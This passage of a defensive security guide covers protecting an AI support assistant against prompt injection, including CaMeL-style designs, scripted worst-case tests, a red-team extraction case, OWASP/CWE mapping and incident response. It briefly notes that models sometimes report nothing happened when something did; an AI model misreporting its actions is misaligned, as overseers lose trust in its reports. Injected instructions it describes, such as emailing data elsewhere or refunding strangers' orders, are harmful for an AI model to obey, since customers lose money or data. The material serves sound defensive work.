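| Peters-Gill and colleagues | Five, from Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to Claude Fable 5 | Down 21.6 percentage points on average, and 13.4 for the two strongest |
| Garby and colleagues | GPT-5.2 and MiMo-v2.5 | From 66.7% and 70.8% to 37.5% for both |
| Xu and colleagues | 15 open-weight models | From 59.4% to 24.9% |

Planning seems to cause fewer failures as models get better at writing programs. Some of the small models in Xu and colleagues' study failed at this step, and one produced no working program in 68% of its runs. Failures caused by the policies are harder to reduce with a better model, because a policy that refuses every value from an email will also block a well-written program that uses one.

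CaMeL also uses more tokens, which makes each task slower and more expensive. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that for a typical task with GPT-4o, CaMeL needed 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent.

Strong models now resist many of the benchmark's attacks without help, so CaMeL's drawbacks are harder to justify on benchmark results alone. With no defence added, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks in Peters-Gill and colleagues' version of AgentDojo, and Claude Fable 5 resisted all but 1.5%. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading this as general robustness, because attackers who adapted to their target succeeded against every leading model in a large test. The case for CaMeL is therefore strongest where one bad call would do serious damage and the tasks are regular enough to plan in advance.

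### Successors to CaMeL in 2026

Several groups have tried to complete more tasks than CaMeL while keeping its protection, or to close gaps in its tracking. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL sometimes loses a label. For example, inserting an untrusted value into a longer text made the result count as trusted. They built a small programming language and gave a computer-checked proof that its labels follow the data correctly. Their agent, Randori, completed 65% to 75% of the banking tasks with its checks on, about twice as many as CaMeL did with policies.

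Part of that gain comes from a feature called endorsement, which lets the planning model mark an untrusted value as acceptable for a particular use. An endorsement resembles the verdicts a support assistant announces, except that the planning model makes it before any outside text reaches the agent. Two of 1,296 attacks succeeded against Randori. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment described in it, and the attacker had replaced the file. Without endorsement, Randori blocked that attack but completed fewer tasks.

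CaMeLoT, a system by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole program before any tool runs. It can enforce rules about order, such as requiring an approval before a refund. CaMeL can't easily express such rules because it checks each call separately. CaMeLoT reproduced 22 of the 28 CaMeL policies the team examined. The other six depend on facts that are known only while the program runs, such as who can currently read a shared file, so CaMeL still handles them.

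*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose unsafe programs are also rejected before they run. The agent writes its code in Scala, and the compiler tracks which files and connections each piece of code can use. Code that processes secret data may not use any of them, so it has no way to send the data out. The researchers report no significant loss in completed tasks.

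Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL's protection can fail when one agent passes text to another. A main agent put text from a database into its instructions to a second agent, which treated all of it as a trusted request, including an attacker's instruction to email the data elsewhere. Both agents were running CaMeL, but the text lost its label when it passed between them. Their version, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately and keeps the labels on the data. Any text that the shop's main agent passes to the refund agent needs the same treatment.

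Xu and colleagues propose a simpler design, CapLite. Before the model reads any outside data, it lists the actions it will take. Ordinary code then refuses an action unless the user's own request contains every value that determines whom or what the action affects, such as a recipient or an amount. None of the 13,935 attacks succeeded, and CapLite used less than a fifth of CaMeL's text tokens. However, it completed only 28.1% of the harmless tasks, and like CaMeL, it would accept a stranger's order number if customer 1042 typed it in.

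### Keeping the rules up to date

The most practical objection to all these designs is that someone has to write the rules and keep them correct as the tools change. *The Same Zero* (2026) gives an example from its own gate, which looked for the target of an action in fields such as `recipient`, `to` and `email`. The email tool in AgentDojo used `recipients`, `cc` and `bcc`, which the gate did not check.

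ScopeGate could fail in the same way, because it checks only the fields that its policy mentions. If the shop added a `payout_account` argument to its refund tool and nobody updated the policy, the model could fill in any account. The shop can prevent this by extending the default refusal from tools to arguments, so that a call fails if any argument lacks a rule. A forgotten update would then cause a visible error.

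CapLite derives its rules from the tool descriptions, which avoids most of the work of writing them by hand. It treats every argument of a tool that changes something as sensitive unless the description marks it as free text, a date or a simple setting. This default is sensible but imperfect. Xu and colleagues compared the result with labels from a separate model, which marked 17 of the 79 arguments for stricter treatment, including a permission for sharing files. CapLite had classed those 17 as dates or simple settings, so hidden text could still, for instance, move a booking to another day.

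 CapLite had classed those 17 as dates or simple settings, so hidden text could, for instance, still move a booking to another day.

Having users write the permission rules doesn't seem to solve the problem either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people who wrote their own rules blocked fewer of an agent's excessive actions than people using two other designs. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead under those rules, users had approved 133 when their rules had the agent ask them.

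### Legitimate requests that the check refuses

A strict check will refuse some requests that it should allow. The gate in *The Same Zero* cut successful attacks on AgentDojo from 4.3% to 0.5%, but completed tasks also fell, from 86.6% to 79.7%. A cruder defence, which hid tools that seemed irrelevant to the task, stopped every attack, but only 25% of the tasks were completed. In Nikolaou and colleagues' comparison, CaMeL and CaMeLoT each blocked 17 of 97 tasks that contained no attack.

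A rule causes honest users less trouble when it matches what they need. The shop's ownership check should cause little, because customers rarely have a good reason to refund someone else's order. The present that customer 1043 bought for customer 1042 is an exception, because customer 1042 may reasonably want to return it and the check will block the refund. The shop can add a rule for gifts, such as a return code that the backend creates with the order and sends with the parcel. It shouldn't let the model decide which customers' stories are convincing.

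Another option is to ask the user whenever the check is inconclusive, but this works only if the questions are rare. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and file systems. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, often because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) suggests attaching an approval to a decision instead of a single call. Once customer 1042 has confirmed the return of a scarf, the assistant could create the shipping label, issue the refund and send the receipt without asking again, as long as the order and amount stay the same.

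### Harmful actions within permission

The hardest objection is that a permission check can't stop a harmful action that the permissions allow. Leong's agent deleted files it was allowed to delete, and Randori paid a bill that the user had told it to pay. In the shop, the same problem would be a refund for a coat that customer 1042 wanted to keep.

Better rules can turn some of these cases into ordinary refusals. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested an attack that split a large payment into pieces, each small enough to need no approval. The attack succeeded every time when the policy checked each payment separately, and never when the policy also limited the total over a period. ScopeGate's ceiling applies to single calls, so the shop would need to add such a limit. The running total has to come from the payment service's records, because a total kept by the model would be another number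 an attacker could change.

When the host issues a permission also matters. If it issues permission to refund an order only after the customer has opened the returns page for that order, no such permission exists when the model reads a hidden instruction in a page about washing coats. In the remaining cases, the host must accept only customer 1042's own confirmation, given on a screen the host controls, as evidence of what that customer wants.

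## Testing an assistant for model-written credentials

If the shop's assistant is already live, the shop should list everything the model writes that the backend acts on, then test each item without the model. Chatting with the assistant is a poor way to look for missing checks, because one can go unnoticed for months if the model behaves well.

### Listing what leaves the model

The list should include every field, phrase and tool call that can change what the backend permits. Most appear in the tool descriptions the host sends to the model, in code that searches the model's replies for a phrase, and in messages between agents. For each item, the developer records who else could have determined its content and which fact the backend checks that the model can't write.

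This is the list for the shop before any repairs, including the extra arguments from earlier examples:

| Model output | Who else could have determined it | What the shop checks now | Independent fact it should check |
|---|---|---|---|
| `order_id` | The customer, or the writer of an email or web page | That the order's owner matches `customer_id` | The order's owner, compared with the session |
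| `customer_id` | The same people | Nothing | None; remove the argument and use the session |
| `amount` | The same people | That it is a number | The order's price, minus earlier refunds |
| `access_token` | Anyone whose token appears in the context | The signature | None; remove the argument and let the host attach the token |
| A temporary password | A customer who suggests one | Its length | None; let the server issue a reset code |
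| `identity_verified=true` | A customer who claims to have passed a check | Nothing | The authentication service's record |
| `user_confirmed=true` | The writer of a document that mentions approval | Nothing | The host's record of the customer's click |
| A call to `unlock_account` | Anyone who persuades the model | Nothing, because the rule is in the prompt | A record of a completed recovery |
| A message to the refund agent | Anyone whose text the main agent has read | Nothing | The customer number and limits that the host passes on |

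A row probably contains a flaw if the check in the third column is missing or depends on another value from the model, as it does in the first row.

AppSec Labs, which publishes test cases for AI applications, advises testers to find out whether each check takes place in the prompt, in the code that routes tool calls, or in the service that runs them. It does not count an instruction to the model as a check. It also advises testers to look for values that contain more than they should, such as part of a database query, a file path or a field the normal interface never sends.

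### Replacing the model with a script

The decisive test replaces the model with a short script that always writes the worst output the tool-call format permits. In a test copy of the repaired shop, it could look like this:

```
def worst_case(context):
    return tool_call("request_refund", order_id=7781)

def test_strangers_order():
    chat = open_chat(customer=1042, model=worst_case)
    chat.send("Hello")
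    assert pending_refunds(order=7781) == []
    assert payments.refunds(order=7781) == []
```

The script ignores the customer's message and requests a refund for customer 1043's order. The session, the host's checks, the database and the payment service's code are all real, so if a refund appears, the backend has a flaw. The tester doesn't need to find a prompt that would make a model write this call, because a hidden instruction or an ordinary mistake could lead a model to write it later.

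Comparing the script with the live model separates a backend flaw from a model's good behaviour:

| | Backend refuses the scripted call | Backend accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| **Live model never writes the call** | The check works | The model's behaviour hides a flaw |
| **Live model sometimes writes it** | The check works, and customers may see extra refusals | Customers can already trigger the flaw |

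Quarkslab's medical assistant belonged in the top right cell while the rule in its prompt seemed to protect other patients' records. A script requesting patient 2's history would have exposed the flaw on the first run.

As a control, the same script should bring up the confirmation screen when run with order 7790, which belongs to customer 1042. If it doesn't, the shop may be refusing order 7781 only because refunds don't work in the test environment. The test should also check the payment records instead of the chat, since models sometimes report that nothing happened when something did.

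A useful test is to send the same request directly to the payment service under the assistant's account. If the host refuses the refund but the payment service would pay it, the shop depends entirely on the host's check. A new tool or nightly job that skips the host would then bring the flaw back.

A script tests only the outputs that someone thought of, but a program can generate many more, including invisible characters and odd values such as the NaN that got past an early version of ScopeGate. A script cannot test whether customer 1042 wanted to return the coat.

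### Testing with two accounts

The scripted test used one customer's session. Running the same calls in both customers' sessions shows whether the result depends on who is logged in:

| Scripted call | Customer 1042's session | Customer 1043's session |
|---|---|---|
| `request_refund(order_id=7790)` | Confirmation screen | "Order not found" |
| `request_refund(order_id=7781)` | "Order not found" | Confirmation screen |

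If a row gives the same answer in both sessions, the shop isn't applying the ownership check.

Both accounts should be ordinary customers. A test with one customer and one administrator can show that customers can't use staff tools, but not that customers are safe from each other. The US non-profit MITRE catalogues software flaws in its Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), where *CWE-862* warns that role-based permissions may not protect users from others in the same role. The shop also needs a third account, for a support worker, to test the boundary between customers and staff.

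The tester should repeat the calls while both customers are online, which can reveal a host that keeps one identity in an object shared by all requests. The test should also cover every route to a refund, including sub-agents and scheduled jobs. To test a sub-agent, the tester can script the main agent to send it "Customer 1043 wants a refund for order 7781" from customer 1042's chat. AppSec Labs treats it as a warning sign when a system works out the user's identity once and reuses it for later steps.

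A successful test moves money or opens an account, so AppSec Labs asks for a non-production environment. The tester also needs to see the tool calls themselves, through logs or a proxy.

### Credentials that the backend should refuse

Each of the next tests starts with a working credential and changes one thing about it. If a token is both expired and from the wrong issuer, a refusal doesn't show which check caught it.

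| What the tester submits | Check that should refuse it |
|---|---|
| A correctly signed token that expired an hour ago | Expiry |
| A current, correctly signed token for the order service, sent to the payment service | Audience |
| A token with plausible claims and random characters in place of the signature | Signature |
| An eight-character reset code that the shop never issued | Lookup in the shop's records |
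| A genuine reset code for customer 1042, submitted for customer 1043's account | The account in the code's record |
| `user_confirmed=true`, when nobody has pressed the button | The host's confirmation record |

The test copy of the login service has to sign the first two tokens, because an ordinary tester can't. An hour is long enough to avoid confusion with the few minutes of leeway that the JSON Web Token standard allows for differences between clocks.

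If a tool still accepts the credential as an argument, the script should submit the credential in a tool call, as the model would. Otherwise, the tester can send it directly to the service that checks it.

To test consent, the script requests a refund for order 7790 and then tries to call `confirm_refund` without anyone touching the confirmation screen. The payment records should show no refund. When the tester then presses the button, the shop should refund the order and amount shown on the screen, and a second press should do nothing. AppSec Labs includes a similar test, which checks whether the model can supply a confirmation on the user's behalf.

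### What repeated prompting can show

Testing the live model is still useful because one successful attack proves that a flaw exists. Testers can also run many trials to compare two models or prompts, or to estimate how often a model makes an honest mistake or the checks block legitimate requests. A long run without failures is harder to interpret.

Suppose the shop tries 150 times to get a refund for a stranger's order, and the model never requests one. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)¹⁵⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

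*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/150) ≈ 0.020, or 2%.

For larger numbers of trials, 3 divided by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer. The last column applies each bound to a million calls of the kind tested:

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound | Wrong calls per million at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 2% | 20,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

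The true error rate may be much lower than the bound, and could be zero. But even a rate of 0.1% means 1,000 wrong calls in a million. If the backend doesn't check who owns an order, each of those calls could refund a stranger's order.

The trials may also be less independent than they seem. If the shop tries 15 wordings ten times each, and the wording alone decides the outcome, it has only 15 independent results and the upper bound is about 18%. A bound applies only to the model version, prompt and tools tested, so changing any of them requires new trials.

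These bounds assume that future requests will resemble the tested ones, so they don't cover an attacker who adapts. *I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please* (El Yadini, 2026) describes a Quarkslab red-team exercise against a customer's support assistant. The first 130 attempts to extract internal information failed. If they had been independent trials of one kind of request, the upper bound would have been about 2.3%.

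The team then succeeded on attempt 131 with a kind of request it had only just begun to try. After that, a small script was enough to collect the assistant's internal documents, subject by subject. The earlier failures could not be used to estimate how often this kind of request would work. An attacker looks for such a method and, after finding one, has no reason to return to the requests that failed.

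### OWASP and CWE categories

Standard categories help a security team compare findings and assign them to the right developers. OWASP, a community that publishes widely used lists of security risks, has one list for applications that use language models and another for agents. OWASP (2026) released the current edition of the language model list on August 3, and the agent list first appeared in December 2025.

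According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the two categories that fit best have changed rank, with excessive agency rising from sixth to third and improper output handling falling from fifth to tenth. The category numbers changed with the ranks, so a report that cites only "LLM06" is ambiguous, because it meant excessive agency in the 2025 edition and now means unbounded consumption. AppSec Labs still uses the 2025 numbers.

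- **Improper output handling (LLM10:2026)** covers applications that pass model output to other components without enough validation, as OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* defined it in the previous edition. A backend that trusts `customer_id=1043` fits this description.
- **Excessive agency (LLM03:2026)** covers assistants with more power than their task requires, such as an account that can refund every customer's orders.
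- **Identity and privilege abuse (ASI03 on the agentic list)** includes confused deputies and permissions that pass between agents, according to Aikido, a security company.
- **Tool misuse and exploitation (ASI02)** covers an agent that uses a legitimate tool in an unintended way, such as refunding the coat because of a hidden instruction.

A real token in the context is a case of hidden context exposure (LLM08:2026). Invicti quotes OWASP's advice to assume during design that people can discover anything in the context.

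OWASP's categories describe risks, while CWE entries describe the mistake in the software. The three most relevant entries differ in which part of the check is missing:

| CWE entry | The mistake | Example in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| CWE-639, authorization bypass through a user-controlled key | Changing an identifier gives one user access to another's data | The refund tool compares the order's owner with a `customer_id` from the model |
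| CWE-862, missing authorization | The product performs no authorization check | `unlock_account` runs whenever the model calls it |
| CWE-441, confused deputy | A program forwards a request without preserving who made it | The host requests the refund under its own account and leaves out the session's customer |

A finding can fit more than one CWE entry. MITRE's *CWE-639* calls for a check on every access to a record, and also covers a flag that gives a user administrator status. A model-written `role="admin"` can be such a flag. MITRE's *CWE-441* requires the original requester's identity to reach the final target unchanged. This entry fits best when the target is outside the product's control, such as another company's payment service. For `identity_verified=true`, CWE-862 is usually the closest of the three, because the backend never checks the authentication service's record.

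When MITRE introduced *CWE-1426*, improper validation of generative AI output, in 2024, it discouraged analysts from assigning this entry to real vulnerabilities, although the name makes it look like an obvious choice. MITRE told them to look for a better-known underlying flaw instead. MITRE's list of AI-related weaknesses, *CWE VIEW*, included CWE-862 in April 2026 but neither of the other two, so a tester who searches only that list will miss them.

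The current edition is CWE 5.0, which came out on October 28 and made major changes to 1,179 entries, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026). A report should therefore give the edition along with the CWE number.

MITRE rates automated source code analysis as highly effective for CWE-639 but of limited use for CWE-862, because such tools have difficulty recognizing a product's own authorization rules. AppSec Labs recommends manual testing for both, since no scanner can determine which users should have access to which functions. Someone at the shop has to write down the expected answers, but scripts can then repeat the tests before every release.

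### What the logs must record

Logs allow the shop to find out whether anyone has used a flaw. For each tool call, the host should record the session's identity, the values the model proposed, the decision and the reason for it:

```
{"time":     "2026-12-05T14:30:02Z",
 "session":  "log-58c1",
 "customer": 1042,
 "tool":     "request_refund",
 "proposed": {"order_id": 7781},
 "decision": "deny",
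 "reason":   "order belongs to another customer",
 "policy":   "refunds-v12"}
```

The customer number comes from the session, so an investigator can compare it with the owner of the order. If the host logged only the model's arguments, the original refund call would look normal, because its `customer_id` matches the order. The policy version shows which rules were in force. The log records the real reason for the refusal, even though the customer sees only "Order not found".

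The host should log permitted calls as well as refused ones, because a call that exploits a missing check will be logged as permitted. For an action that changes something, the host should write the log entry before the action starts and add the result afterwards. When a staff member or sub-agent acts for a customer, the entry should name both. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* recommends being able to audit the whole chain of tool calls.

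The log must not become another place to steal credentials, so the host should remove tokens, passwords and one-time codes from the proposed values. For the same reason, the `session` field above holds a reference made for the log, not the session cookie. The model and its tools should not be able to edit the entries.

Auth0's *Trusting AI Output?* advises companies to monitor logged model output for anomalies. In the shop, requests for dozens of different order numbers in one session may come from an attacker, while a rise in refusals across all sessions may follow a change of model.

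Some practitioners trust monitoring more than checks. Larry Maccherone, the founder of Lumenize, argues in the security company ReversingLabs' interviews about the OWASP list that nobody can approve an agent's behaviour in advance, because the agent generates new behaviour on each run. He would rather detect failures quickly and correct their causes. This is a good argument for logs, particularly for harmful actions that the permissions allow. It is weaker against the ownership check, because developers can test that ordinary code before release and it stops a wrong refund before any money moves.

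### Responding to a finding

If the scripted test produces a refund for a stranger's order, the shop should assume that customers can do the same and respond in this order:

1. **Disable the path.** The backend should refuse refund requests from the assistant's account until the repair is ready. A new prompt rule or a hidden button would leave the function open to other callers. The shop should also stop sub-agents and scheduled jobs that use it.
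2. **Revoke what the path issued.** For a refund flaw, this means cancelling pending refunds. For an account recovery flaw, the shop has to cancel reset codes and access tokens, end sessions, and reverse changes to email addresses. Meta likewise cancelled the reset links its support tool had created. Changing a password may not be enough, because an intruder's session can continue.
3. **Review past calls.** The review should go back to the day the path went live, since the first known attack may not have been the first one.

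With complete logs, the shop can apply the missing check to past refunds:

```
SELECT l.* FROM tool_log l
JOIN orders o ON o.id = l.order_id
WHERE l.tool = 'refund_order'
  AND l.decision = 'allow'
  AND o.customer_id <> l.session_customer_id;
```

A person should review each result, because some may be legitimate gift returns. If the old logs don't show which customer the session belonged to, investigators may be able to find out by matching times and request numbers with the web server's logs. The shop should treat any refund it can't match as unresolved, and its owner may need to hear about it.

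Before reopening the path, the shop should turn the call that exposed the flaw into an automated test and run it through every route to a refund. It should rerun the test whenever the code or a tool's arguments change. A new model or prompt doesn't affect the test, which never calls the model.
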